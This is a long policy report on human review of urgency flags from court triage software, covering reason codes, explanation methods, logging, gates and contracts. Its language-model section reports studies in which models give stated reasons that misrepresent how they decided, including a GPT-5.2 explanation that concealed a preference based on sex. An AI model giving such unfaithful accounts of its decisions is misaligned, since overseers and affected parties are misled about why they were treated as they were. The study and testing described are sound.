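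The main criticism of these notices is that a stock reason can mislead. Regulation B includes a sample form with a checklist of common reasons, and a lender may be tempted to tick the closest one. A CFPB circular (2024) on these forms gives the example of an algorithm that refuses someone credit because of her profession. The reason "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would probably not satisfy the law, even if the lender believes that her profession predicts her income. An applicant who read that reason might look for extra hours at work, which wouldn't help.

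Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) object in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that even accurate reasons give the lender a lot of power, because the lender chooses which few factors the applicant hears about. They also distinguish a list of the factors that counted most against the applicant, which helps to justify the decision, from a list of changes that would have led to approval, which helps her to apply again. The same list often can't serve both purposes well.

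The duty to give reasons is still in force, but the CFPB now offers less guidance on it. In May 2025 it withdrew the circular on sample forms, along with a 2022 circular on complex algorithms and dozens of other documents. In its notice (Federal Register, 2025), the agency said that it wanted to reduce compliance burdens and was cutting back its enforcement, and that the withdrawals were not necessarily final. A later rule, in effect since 21 July 2026, removed Regulation B's "effects test", under which a neutral lending policy could be unlawful because of its unequal results (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, 2026). *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) reports that the rule left the notice requirements unchanged. The circular's warning against ticking the closest reason also appears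 to stand, because it came from the regulation's own comments on the forms.

### Rules for a usable list

Each code should refer to something another person can check in the file, such as an eviction date. "Urgent circumstances" is too vague to check, like the "flight risk" that Kentucky's judges gave as a reason. The record should include the document and page as well as the code, so that an auditor doesn't have to search for them.

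The codes should also not overlap. If a list contains both "housing problem" and "loss of home", two clerks may code the same eviction differently, and the count for either code will be unreliable. The court can put the codes in a fixed order and have the reviewer choose the first that fits. Before using the list, it can also have two clerks code the same 50 files, then rewrite any code on which they often disagree.

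A short list of codes is easier to use than a complete one. About eight codes fit on a screen without scrolling, and a reviewer given thirty will probably learn a few and ignore the rest. Reasons that would apply to only two or three cases a year can be recorded as "other".

Codes for accepting a flag should be as specific as those for rejecting it. If the only code for acceptance is "flag correct", the reviewer can choose it without opening the file, but she has to find a fact to reject the flag. It may also help if she chooses the reason before the action, because she then has to look for the fact before she commits to a decision. The software can ask her to check her entry if the reason and action don't match, for example if she accepts a flag but gives the reason that the threat has ended.

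The list needs an "other" code, because without one a reviewer with an unusual reason will tick the closest code, which lenders are not allowed to do. But "other" can easily become the quickest way to finish, so choosing it should open a text box where the reviewer has to name the fact and the page. Software can reject a blank box but not a meaningless phrase, so a supervisor should read these entries every month. If the same reason keeps appearing, it probably deserves its own code. The invented court revises its list if "other" exceeds 5% of actions, or about ten a month. The 5% threshold is only a starting point, since reviewers will probably need "other" more often when a list is new.

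Every record should store the version of the list of reason codes and of the triage software. If code A3 means "harm comes after the hearing" until June and "party needs a different date" from July, a count of A3 for the whole year would combine two unrelated reasons. The court should not reuse the numbers of retired codes, and should give a code a new number if a change in its wording would change which cases fit it. The software version matters because an update can double the number of flags of one kind overnight, and without a record of the version, the increase might look like a change in the cases.

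### Codes, free text or both

A code is quick to choose and easy to count, but it can't explain an unusual decision. Free text can, but it takes longer to write, and someone has to read it before the court can count the reasons. The writer may also copy private details, such as a diagnosis, from the case file into a record that more people see.

The table compares the options for the invented court's ten flags a day. As before, choosing a code takes a minute and writing a reason takes two.

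| What the reviewer records | Time a day | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A code for every flag | 10 minutes | Says little about unusual cases |
| Free text for every flag | 20 minutes | Hard to count, and likely to fill up with stock phrases |
| A code and text for every flag | 30 minutes | Takes half the hour she has for flags |
| A code for every flag, and text for two in ten | 14 minutes | The court has to define when text is necessary |

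The last option gives most courts the most benefit for the effort. The reviewer would write text when she chooses "other", changes the suggested date or decides a high-level flag. The antibiotic trial, where clinicians typed their own reasons, somewhat supports asking for text more often. But a reviewer who has to write something for every flag is more likely to paste the same sentence each time.

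### Finding the flag reason in a points score

The court also has to know how the software determines the reason for each flag. For a fixed rule, the reason is the rule that triggered the flag. Identifying the reasons takes more work when the software uses a score that adds up points, because several factors contribute to each flag.

Suppose the invented court's software gives points for four factors and raises a flag at 55 points. One tenant's case has 75. To rank the factors, the software can subtract each factor's average points from the points that factor received in her case. This is the usual method for linear models, where a factor's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value in the case and a reference value.

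The result depends on which cases the software averages. The table compares the tenant's case with all cases, and then with near misses (cases that scored between 45 and 54 points).

| Factor | Tenant's points | Average, all cases | Difference | Average, near misses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of harm (up to 35 points, more if it is close) | 35 | 3 | 32 | 28 | 7 |
| Medical letter | 15 | 1 | 14 | 3 | 12 |
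| Housing case | 15 | 4 | 11 | 9 | 6 |
| No lawyer | 10 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 75 | 14 | 61 | 48 | 27 |

The eviction date is the main reason for the flag when the case is compared with all cases, but the medical letter is the main reason when it is compared with the near misses, because most near misses also have a date and few have a letter. Both rankings are arithmetically correct. The CFPB allows lenders to compare a refused applicant either with everyone who applied or with those who scored at or just above the pass mark.

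Grouping the factors can change the ranking again. If the supplier treats the date and the housing case as one factor, "loss of home", that factor differs from the near misses by 13 points and ranks above the medical letter.

It is more useful for a reviewer to know which fact the flag depends on. Removing the eviction date would lower the case to 40 points and cancel the flag. Removing any other factor would leave the flag in place; without the medical letter, for example, the case would still have 60 points. The software should therefore direct the reviewer to the eviction notice first. A simple rule is to name the fact whose removal would cancel the flag or, if there isn't exactly one, to list the two largest differences from the average case. Whatever rule the court chooses, it should write it down and apply it to every case. Otherwise, the supplier can choose the comparison that makes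 each flag look best.

### Complex models

The points method works because each factor adds the same amount whatever else is in the file. In a more complex model, an eviction date might count for more if the tenant is also ill. The supplier then has to decide how to divide the joint effect between the date and the illness.

Many suppliers use Shapley values, which come from game theory. To calculate them, a program starts with a reference case and switches its factors, one at a time, to their values in the real case, recording how much each switch changes the score. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the changes for each factor. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, proposes a version of this for credit refusals. SHAP, a widely used tool, estimates similar values. LIME, also common, fits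 a simple linear model to the complex model's results for cases close to the real one.

An example from Shanklin and colleagues shows how a list of reasons based on Shapley values can omit the factors whose correction would lower a score most. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit checks add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. A Shapley value averages what a factor adds over every order in which the factors could be considered. The short history adds 4 in the half of the orders where it comes after the heavy credit use and nothing in the rest, so its value is 2, as is that of credit use. A notice with room for two reasons would therefore name the late payments and the credit checks, although correcting either of the omitted factors would lower the score by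 4, more than correcting either of the named ones. If the figure for credit use was a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

A court could have the same problem, and a reason code could send the reviewer to the wrong page. Naming the fact whose removal would cancel the flag avoids this here, but the rule fails when either of two facts is enough to raise the flag. Removing one would then leave the flag in place, so neither would count as the reason. The court therefore needs the fallback of listing both.

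Rankings from these tools can also be unstable. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, explain that SHAP's results depend on the reference values, and that factors equally able to change an outcome can get different scores. In one of their examples, a woman was refused credit. Only two factors that she could change could have led to approval, and neither was among SHAP's top four. LIME tests random variations of a case, so two runs can rank the factors differently. The court should have the supplier rerun the explanation with several reasonable reference cases. If the top reason keeps changing, the reason given should be that no single factor explains the flag.

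An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model behaved, but faithfulness is hard to test. One test keeps only the passages that the explanation names and checks whether the score stays high. Another deletes those passages and checks whether the score falls. Suppose a tenant's eviction date appears in both the notice and her letter, and the explanation names only the notice. The explanation passes the first test because the notice alone is enough for the flag, but it fails the second because the software still finds the date in the letter. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and they argue that the right test depends on what the explanation is for. A reviewer mostly needs to find the facts behind the flag, so the court should use the deletion test and remove every copy of the named fact.

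### Language models

A language model can write its reason in plain English, which is easier to read and to believe than a table of contributions. But the reason is also generated text and may not match what led to the flag. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that these models have no access to the internal processes behind their outputs. It also notes that the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. A court should save the explanation when the software raises the flag, because one generated later for a complaint could be different.

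The most encouraging evidence that explanations reflect how models decide comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 18 models short descriptions of people and asked questions such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to resign. Other models then tried to predict how each model would answer if one or two details changed. If an explanation reflects how a model decides, reading it should improve those predictions. It did for all 18 models, closing 11% to 37% of the gap between the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and a perfect score. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones.

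However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictor models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, explaining that the numbers were equal and it should avoid active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men. A court would want to know about such a hidden preference, but could not have learned of it from the explanation.

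Larger models may explain themselves better, but the evidence is mixed. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten openly available models to change a text just enough to reverse their own answer. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found a similar trend among smaller models but no clear one among the leading commercial models. They also cite two 2025 studies with conflicting results. Faithfulness improved with size in the study by Noah Siegel and colleagues, but got worse in the one by Katie Matton and colleagues.

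Kalyvas and colleagues also found that a convincing explanation can be less faithful. When they asked the models to identify the key evidence first, the models' changes more closely matched the passages people had marked as important, but reversed the answer less often. A supplier could easily make its reasons less faithful without noticing, by adjusting its instructions to the model until court staff like the reasons.

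Reasons that cite something missing, such as "no proof of service", need particular care because courts use many of them. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small open models choose between several short profiles and say what a rejected one lacked. In about 32% of the specific answers, the profile did contain the supposedly missing fact. Where the fact really was missing, he added it and asked again. In one group of three models, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, so the stated reason seemed to matter, but he did not find the same effect in a second group. These results come from one researcher and from models much weaker than the best now available, so the 32% shouldn't be treated as an estimate for a court's software.

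Researchers are trying to train models to give more faithful reasons. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes rewarding a model for naming only the factors that tests show influenced its decision. It warns that explanations unconnected to the decision become "a fabricated paper trail". If a court stored such explanations as flag reasons, its records would not show why the cases were flagged.

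For now, it is safer not to let a language model explain its own flags. The model can instead find facts, such as an eviction date and the page it is on, and a fixed rule can compare the date with the ordinary hearing date and raise the flag. The stated reason is then exact, because it is the rule that raised the flag. The model may still misread the date, but the reviewer can check the date against the page in seconds, and an ordinary program can check that any passage the model quotes appears in the document. The rules cover only dangers that somebody thought to list, so staff still need a way to raise a flag by hand.

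### A list for the invented court

The invented court uses six reason codes for urgency flags. The software gives each fact the first code on the list that fits, so a child's illness is coded F2 and an adult's is coded F4. It records one or two codes for each flag, with the document and page that support them.

| Code | Flag reason |
|---|---|
| F1 | Loss of home: a document gives a date for eviction or repossession |
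| F2 | Risk to a child's health, safety or care |
| F3 | Threat of violence to an adult |
| F4 | An adult's illness, or loss of water, heating or power |
| F5 | Another loss with a date, such as the sale of disputed property |
| F6 | No single reason: the flag rests on signs that no one passage shows, or the top reason changes when the supplier reruns the explanation |

An F6 flag tells the reviewer that she has to read the whole file.

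She then chooses one of eight action reasons. She starts at the top and stops at the first that fits.

| Code | Action reason | Usual action |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | The fact behind the flag is missing, misread or about someone else, and nothing else in the file is urgent | Reject |
| A2 | The threat was real but has ended | Reject |
| A3 | The harm would come after the ordinary hearing date | Reject |
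| A4 | An earlier hearing would not prevent or reduce the harm | Reject |
| A5 | The case needs an early hearing, but on a different date from the one suggested (text required) | Change |
| A6 | The harm has a date before the ordinary hearing, and an earlier hearing could prevent or reduce it | Accept or raise by hand |
| A7 | The harm is already happening or could happen any day, and an earlier hearing could prevent or reduce it | Accept or raise by hand |
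| A8 | Other (text required) | Any |

The list has more codes for rejecting a flag than for accepting one because a flag can be wrong in more ways than it can be right. The reviewer must cite a document and page for every code, so accepting a flag takes as much work as rejecting one. For A1, the reviewer cites the passage the software misread or the place where the missing fact should be. Whether the parties see all of these codes is a separate decision.

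Three cases show how the codes work together.

| | Tenant facing eviction | Van due to be sold | Home without water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag reason | F1: eviction notice, page 1 | F5: claimant's letter, page 2 | None: 25 points, no flag |
| Action | Accept | Reject | Raise by hand, then accept |
| Action reason | A6: eviction notice, page 1 | A2: joint email, page 1 | A7: plumber's report, page 1 |
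| Hearing | In 5 days | In the ordinary order | In 5 days |
| Versions | List 1, software 3.2 | List 1, software 3.2 | List 1, software 3.2 |

The tenant with 75 points faces eviction in nine days. Removing the eviction date would cancel the flag, so the software records F1. The reviewer checks the date on the notice and finds no later letter from the landlord, so A1 and A2 don't apply. The eviction would come before the ordinary hearing, and a judge could stop it, which rules out A3 and A4. The tenant can attend a hearing in five days, so the reviewer doesn't need A5 and accepts the flag under A6.

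In the second case, a small firm wants its van back from a garage that has threatened to sell it in two weeks. The software flags the threat in the firm's letter. But in a later email, both sides agree that the garage will keep the van until the hearing, so a clerk can reject the flag without asking a judge to settle the facts. If A2 often appears beside F5, the court will know that the software tends to miss later agreements.

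The third claimant has no lawyer and described her claim as a dispute about repairs. The software gives her 15 points for a housing case and 10 for having no lawyer, well short of 55. At the counter, she tells a clerk that her flat has had no running water for three days and shows him a plumber's report. He scans the report into the file and raises a flag. The reviewer confirms it under A7, so that the same person doesn't both request and approve an early hearing. The flag reason stays at "none" because the software didn't find her problem, even though F4 would describe it. That entry lets the court count her among the urgent cases its software missed.

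## Putting the requirement into rules, software and contracts

To make the confirmation step and the reason codes compulsory, a court needs a rule that binds judges and staff, software that stops unconfirmed flags from taking effect, and a contract that binds the supplier. A gap in any of these can make the others ineffective. For instance, if the supplier adds an "accept all" button in an update, staff may break the rule every day without noticing.

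### Rules, orders and policies

A court can put the requirement in a court rule, an administrative order or an internal policy. The details vary between countries and states, but the main differences are usually these:

| | Who makes it | How long it takes | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court rule | A body with legal power to make rules for the courts | Often a year or more | Judges, and usually parties, who can ask a judge to apply it |
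| Administrative order | A chief judge or senior administrator, under existing powers | Weeks or months | Whoever issued it, and sometimes parties |
| Internal policy | The court's management | Days or weeks | Managers, through supervision and discipline |

California took about 16 months to put a court rule on generative AI, which produces new text or images, into effect. The state's chief justice launched a task force in May 2024, according to *California Judicial Council implements rule for generative artificial intelligence use in court* (So, 2025). The task force published a model policy in February 2025 (Hill, 2025, *Rule and Standard for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court-Related Work*). The Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts, adopted the rule that July, and it took effect on 1 September. Under the *Amendment to the California Rules of Court*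 (Judicial Council of California, 2025), each court that didn't ban generative AI had until 15 December to adopt its own policy. *Where Calif. State Courts Landed On Generative AI Use Rules* (Sawicki, 2026) reported in March that most of the state's 58 trial courts had chosen to allow it.

Orders and policies can be quicker. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) took effect less than ten weeks after the judge signed it, not counting drafting time. The Washington, DC courts drafted an internal policy in the first stage of a year-long project so that staff had some protection while planning continued, according to their *AI Strategic Planning Roadmap* (2025).

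A document's name doesn't reliably show how binding it is. New York's order adds a part to the state's court rules, but each court can decide whether to adopt the model rule it contains. The Arkansas Supreme Court issued an administrative order on AI. According to Denning's *Artificial Intelligence, Local Orders, and the Courts*, North Carolina's highest court has no rule or policy on AI, and only one trial court district has adopted an order. California's rule lists what policies must require of staff, and of judges when they aren't deciding cases. A companion standard lists what judges "should" do when they are deciding cases. If ruling on an urgency flag counts as deciding a case, the weaker standard applies to the judge.

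Under New York's model rule, a party who signs a court filing certifies that she has checked it for fabricated material, and the court can penalise her if she hasn't. A separate internal policy, described in Law360's *NY State Courts Release AI Rules For Judges, Staff*, covers the court system's own judges and staff. A party would probably find it harder to enforce such a policy against a clerk who had failed to check a flag.

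It makes sense to use all three types of document. The requirement itself belongs in a rule, because parties can usually rely on a rule and a busy manager can't waive it. An administrative order can name the reviewers, their deputies and the time limits. The reason codes can go in an internal policy, because the court will need to revise them often. A court that is about to switch on its software can begin with an order and replace it with a rule later.

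### What American court policies cover

Few existing American policies would impose this requirement. Many cover only generative AI, so they would apply to a language model that writes a reason for a flag but might not apply to a statistical model that only gives each case a score. California's rule requires "reasonable steps" to verify the output, but not a log or a recorded reason.

The National Center for State Courts (NCSC) quotes policies from eight states in its 2025 guide. Six states limit staff to tools or purposes the court has approved. South Dakota and the Kentucky courts' technology office instead set conditions that staff must follow. The NCSC warns that these policies change, so they are best read as examples.

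These policies seem to be written for chatbots, and some provisions would have odd effects on triage. Under South Dakota's policy, generative AI shouldn't make decisions or provide recommendations, which appears to rule out flags from a language model even if a judge confirms each one. Utah's list of permitted purposes doesn't include triage. Connecticut requires a supervisor's approval for each use of a language model. If the invented court used a model to read every new filing, that rule, taken literally, would require 100 approvals a day before the software flagged anything.

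Kentucky's policy comes closest to a confirmation step, because it requires knowledgeable people to review an output before anyone acts on it. But it covers only the technology office, and none of the provisions quoted in the guide requires a reason for accepting or rejecting an output.

NCSC's *Principles and Practices for AI in State Courts* (2025) recommends a person "in the loop" for any high-risk use, and appropriate oversight before a court relies on AI output in case management. For minimal-risk uses, a person need only monitor the process. This guidance fits well with sorting flags by the harm they can do, but courts don't have to follow it. Indiana's model terms are also optional. *From Guardrails to Toolkit* (O'Malley, 2026) explains that the state's Supreme Court approved them for trial courts, and that each court can adopt, reject or change them because courts differ in staff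 and resources.

### A model clause

A court could adopt a clause like this one:

> (1) A triage flag does not alter the routing or timing of a case until a named reviewer has looked at that case, accepted or changed the flag, and recorded an action reason. (2) Until then, the case keeps the routing and timing it would have had without the flag. (3) A reviewer who rejects a flag also records an action reason. (4) If a flag takes effect in breach of (1), the court restores the earlier routing and timing, unless a judge decides that this would do more harm. (5) The chief judge may, by published order, exempt a type of flag if a mistake could cause only a small inconvenience that staff can easily correct.

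Paragraph 1 refers to "that case", so a reviewer can't comply by accepting twenty flags at once. It limits the effect of a flag as well as the actions of staff, so it also covers a program that changes hearing dates overnight. Judges keep their ordinary power to move a case for reasons unrelated to a flag.

Without paragraph 4, a court could admit that it had broken the rule and still leave the case where the software put it. The exception is there because some unconfirmed flags will be correct. If a tenant faces eviction next week, sending her back to a 45-day queue would punish her for the court's mistake.

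Paragraph 5 covers only the low-level flags that a court may exempt after testing. A flag that changes nothing in any individual case doesn't need an exemption, because paragraph 1 doesn't apply to it.

### The software gate

Staff can forget a rule, so the software should make the rule hard to break. One way is to give each flag a state that can change only in a fixed order.

| State | What has happened | Effect on the case |
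|---|---|---|
| Raised | The software has flagged the case and saved the flag reason | None |
| Under review | A named reviewer has opened the file | None |
| Confirmed | She has accepted or changed the flag and chosen an action reason | None yet |
| Rejected | She has rejected the flag and chosen an action reason | None |
| In effect | The gate has checked the record and changed the routing or timing | The case moves |
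| Reversed | A named person has undone the change and recorded why | The case returns to its old place, if that is still possible |

"Confirmed" and "in effect" are separate states so that the gate can check the record for a reviewer's name, an action reason and a free hearing slot before the flag takes effect. If any of these is missing, the flag goes back to the reviewer. If nobody answers a flag, it stays "raised" or "under review" while it passes to the deputy and then to a duty judge.

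The case moves only when the gate puts a confirmed flag into effect, so the court can focus its safeguards on that step. The triage software's account should have permission to read files and raise flags, but not to change a track or a hearing date. Only the gate should be able to make those changes in response to a flag, and only if the confirmation is complete.

A rejected flag stays closed. If a later document makes the case urgent, the software raises a new flag, and the earlier rejection stays on record.

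### What to log

The gate should log an entry each time a flag changes state. The table shows the fields, with entries for the tenant whose eviction is nine days away.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Flag | Number 1187: urgent, hear in 5 days |
| Model version | Software 3.2 |
| Flag reason | F1: eviction notice, page 1 |
| Reviewer | R. Malik, registrar |
| Times | Wednesday: raised 9.10, opened 10.32, confirmed 10.38, in effect 10.39 |
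| Action reason | A6: eviction notice, page 1 (list 1) |
| Old routing and timing | General list, ordinary queue, about 45 days |
| New routing and timing | General list, hearing on Monday |

The log needs both the old routing and the old timing, even when only one has changed, as here. Without them, nobody can tell how far the flag moved the case or reverse the move after a mistake. They are easy to leave out because the case management system usually needs only the current routing and timing.

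Recording the product's version number may not be enough to identify the model that raised a flag. The Texas software learned from each clerk's office separately, so two offices with the same product could have different models. A court with software like this should give every retrained model its own number.

Nobody should be able to edit or delete a log entry. If a reviewer chooses the wrong code, she adds a correction and the original stays visible. The people who run the hearing lists shouldn't control the log, because one of them could move a case improperly and then remove the evidence.

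### What European and Indian law require courts to record

The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, but a supplier could probably meet that duty without recording most of these fields. Under Article 12, a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, the log must identify the people who verified each match. The Act doesn't list what logs for court software must contain, so a log of scores and errors might comply without identifying the reviewer or giving her reason.

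Under Articles 19 and 26, the supplier and the court must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Six months is too short for triage, because a case on a long track may not have reached trial by then. The court should keep the entries at least until the case and any appeal are over. The logging duties, like the others, start in December 2027.

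The draft regulations of the Supreme Court of India require many more records, but mostly about systems rather than individual flags. Regulation 35 requires a technical and ethical assessment before a court approves a system. The assessment must cover the training data, the risk of bias and error, and how a person will stay involved. Regulation 37 requires each court to keep a register of its approved systems, with their purposes, suppliers, audits and incidents. Regulation 39 adds a database of incidents, and regulation 41 allows a year to review systems already in use.

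Regulations 35 to 42 do not require a log entry for each recommendation. An officer must give a reason for skipping verification, but not for accepting, modifying or rejecting an output under regulation 40. An Indian court could therefore have a complete register, a clean audit and a written reason for every unchecked output, and still be unable to explain why a reviewer moved one case ahead of another.

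A High Court could fill this gap without waiting for an amendment. Its AI committee can issue extra directions to suit local needs if they are consistent with the national minimum standards, and its Chief Justice can issue administrative directions. Either could adopt the model clause and the log fields.

### A proposed log for Indian courts

In *Reducing Pendency, Preventing Misuse*, Pathak (2026), an independent researcher, proposes a log for each filing. Her software would help Indian registries find filings that are missing attachments or are likely duplicates. It would use only data such as the type of filing and the number of parties, not the text of documents, so it couldn't find an eviction date in a letter.

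A clerk would have to approve or decline every prompt from the software. The "reasons-recorded intake log" would list the information behind the prompt, a plain-language reason for it, the approver's identity, the times, and a link for undoing the action. A judge or committee would check a sample every month. The undo link is worth copying because it makes mistakes easy to correct. But the reason in the log covers only the software's prompt. A description of how the clerk decided goes on a separate sheet, so a court using this design should add the reason for the clerk's action to the log.

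Pathak tested the design on 2,400 computer-generated filings, 200 for each of 12 simulated weeks. She measured how many filings the registry handled at the first stage without taking up a judge's time unnecessarily.

| Arrangement | Handled by the registry |
|---|---|
| No tool | 63% |
| Fixed rules only | 66% |
| With the log | 69% |
| With the log and explanation sheets | 75% |
| With a register of misuse patterns and a monitoring plan as well | 79% |

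These results don't show that the log would work in a court, because no clerks took part. Pathak suggests that the log helps by making people give reasons when they override the software, but nobody did so in the simulation, so the improvement must come from the simulation's assumptions.

The comparison also can't separate the effect of the log from that of the statistical model that picked out filings for attention. The arrangement with fixed rules had neither, and no arrangement had the model without the log, so the difference between 66% and 69% could come from the model alone.

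Pathak also reports that the flags were 89% accurate under the full design. Accuracy here means agreement with labels produced by the same program that generated the filings. Her margins of error are narrow, but they reflect only variation between simulated weeks, not whether real filings and clerks would behave the same way. Under the full design, exactly one misuse pattern was found every week, which looks more like a setting in the simulation than a result of it.

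She recommends a controlled pilot on real work as the next step. To find out what the log adds, the court would have to use the same model throughout and require reasons for a random half of the flags. Experienced staff could then judge a sample of decisions from each half without knowing which half each decision came from.

### Ways around the gate

A court with a good rule and a complete log can still let flags through without real confirmation. The three easiest ways are a batch-approve button, a pre-filled reason and a direct change to the database. Each needs its own test on a copy of the system, using fake cases.

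A batch-approve button lets a reviewer accept ten flags with one click. The log then shows ten confirmations, each with her name and a reason, although she may not have opened a single file. A tester can check for this by selecting two flags and trying to confirm them together, which the software should refuse. The times in the log can reveal batches that the test missed. If ten flags have the same confirmation time, or one has a confirmation time but no opening time, the reviewer probably didn't look at each case.

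A pre-filled reason is harder to notice because the reviewer still handles each flag separately. The software might fill in A6 for every F1 flag, or reuse the reviewer's last code. The simplest test is to open a flag and press "accept" without choosing a reason. If the software allows this, a default has supplied the reason. The tester should also create a case where the landlord has withdrawn the eviction notice and the software has missed the withdrawal. If A6 is already on the screen when the tester opens the flag, the software has pre-filled the wrong reason.

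A direct database update bypasses the confirmation gate. A technician might run a command that moves every flagged case to an earlier date, perhaps to clear a backlog before a holiday. The log would show no problem because it would have no entries for these changes. One test is to try the same command from the triage software's account; the database should refuse it. A technician with full access may still be able to run it, so the court also needs to compare the log with the case management system's history of changes.

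For that comparison to work, every change of routing or timing must have a recorded source, such as a confirmed flag or a judge's order. Suppose the invented court's case management system shows that 95 cases moved ahead in a month. The log has confirmed flags for 80 of them, and judges ordered nine more. The other six have no recorded source, and someone should find out who moved them. A nightly report could catch such changes before the hearings.

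An unconfirmed flag can also influence people without changing any data. If a listing officer sees a red "urgent" label on a case that is still under review, she may move it to an early slot by hand and record the change as her own decision. The court should therefore hide unconfirmed flags from everyone who doesn't need to review them.

The court should repeat these tests after every update to the triage software or the case management system, because the gate depends on both. In India, regulation 36 would allow a court to run them in an isolated environment before launch. The measures it lists include accuracy, reliability and fairness, but not whether someone can bypass the reviewer, so the court would have to add that.

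### Contract terms

A court rule generally doesn't bind a software company, so the requirement has to be in the contract too. The court can attach the model clause and make the tests a condition of payment. If the contract is already in force, the court may have to wait until renewal to change it. In the meantime, the court can often remove the software's permission to change hearing dates if it controls its own case management system.

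The contract needs at least four terms. The table compares them with regulation 46 of the Indian draft, which covers private suppliers, and with the NCSC guide.

| Term | What the court needs | Supreme Court of India | National Center for State Courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log access | To own the log and copy all of it at any time | Terms on ownership of court data and AI outputs, and access to them | Court ownership of data; decision logs; export when the contract ends |
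| Notice of model changes | Warning, time to test, and a right to refuse | Written approval before anyone retrains or modifies a model using court data | Advance notice, a right to test, and a right to refuse updates that nobody has properly checked |
| Audit rights | To inspect the log and test the gate, or send someone else to do it | A right for the AI Secretariat to inspect the system and its data | A right to audit the supplier's compliance |
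| Shut-off | To stop the flags at once without the supplier's help | Suspension or termination after a breach | A right to end the contract, with or without cause |

Log access matters most when the supplier runs the system on its own computers. Without a clear contract term on access, the supplier could charge for each copy or provide only a monthly summary, which wouldn't show individual decisions. The Texas courts avoided this problem by owning the data, the hardware and the software. The supplier had access to install the product, and the courts' technology department then took full control.

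Notice of model changes gives the court time to test an update by running the old and new versions on the same past cases and counting how many flags change. The NCSC guide is stronger on this point than the Indian draft, which requires approval for changes that use court data, so a supplier that retrained its model on another customer's data might not need approval. If the supplier rents another company's model, such as a language model, that company could change it without telling the court. The contract should therefore require the supplier to keep using the same version or pass on any notice of changes it receives.

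The Indian draft requires an audit at least once a year, but the court must do it in-house and can't share source code or data with an outside company for an audit elsewhere. This protects confidential information, but the AI Secretariat, which inspects suppliers' systems, can also approve some tools and certify others as reliable, so it may end up checking its own decisions. Even without the source code, outsiders could test the gate on fake cases and check a copy of the log from which staff have removed names and private details.

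According to the NCSC guide, sorting cases by urgency or risk may be a good use for software that a court builds itself, because the sorting depends so much on local data and procedures. A court that builds its own software has no supplier contract, but its technology department can still change a model without warning the reviewers, so the court should put the same terms in a written agreement with the department.

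Ending the contract takes too long in an emergency, so besides the right to end it, the court needs a switch that stops new flags within minutes and leaves the case management system running. Pathak would allow up to one working day to undo a harmful change, with a practice run every quarter. India's regulation 42 requires each High Court to have a tested manual fallback and to notify its AI committee within 24 hours if a tool fails.

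Shutting off the software can also delay urgent cases. On an average day, five urgent cases arrive at the invented court and the software flags four of them. While it is off, those four will join the ordinary queue unless staff find them.

The court must then deal with the flags the faulty software has already raised. Unconfirmed flags can go to a clerk, who reads the files without relying on the flag reason. Confirmed flags should stay in effect until someone has checked them, because cancelling them all would also cancel hearings for people who need them. If a faulty version ran for 15 working days at ten flags a day, the reviewer has 150 flags to re-examine, including those she rejected. At six minutes each, that takes 15 hours. She can identify them only if the log records which version raised each flag.

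## Telling parties about flags and letting them object

The log records why a case moved, but the parties can't normally read it. They often know things the court doesn't. A landlord knows he has withdrawn an eviction notice, for instance, and a tenant knows the bailiffs have changed the date. If the court tells them about a flag in time, they can point out a mistake before the hearing.

The court doesn't have to publish the whole program to do this. Category-level disclosure means telling people about the kinds of flag and the kinds of information behind them, without publishing weights, thresholds or other people's data. It should cover:

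- the kinds of flag that the court uses
- the kinds of information that the software uses, and the kinds it doesn't
- what each flag can change
- who confirms it
- how often it is wrong
- how to object.

The information that the software doesn't use is the hardest to state truthfully. If a score adds up points for four factors, the court can list the four and say that nothing else counts. A language model processes the tenant's whole letter, including her name and perhaps her country of birth, so the court can't say that the software never receives this information. The court can say that a name doesn't affect the flag only after testing this, for example by changing the names in a set of files and checking that the flags stay the same.

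The error rates should cover both false flags and missed cases. A party told only that the invented court's software is right 93% of the time will think objecting is pointless.

### Who needs to know what

People need different amounts of detail at different times, so the court can disclose information in four layers.

| Layer | What it contains | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Public register | An entry for each kind of flag | Anyone, online or on paper at the counter |
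| General notice at filing | A few sentences about flags and how to ask for an early hearing | The claimant when she files, and the defendant with the claim |
| Notice when a case is moved | The new date or track, why it changed and how to object | Every party to the case, and anyone who loses a hearing date because of the move |
| Fuller explanation on request | The fact and page behind the flag, the reviewer's reason, and what would have changed the result | Any party to the case, within limits for safety and sealed documents |

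The opposing party needs notice of the flag as much as the person who benefits from it. An early hearing leaves the landlord five days to prepare instead of more than six weeks, and he may be the only person who knows that the threat has ended.

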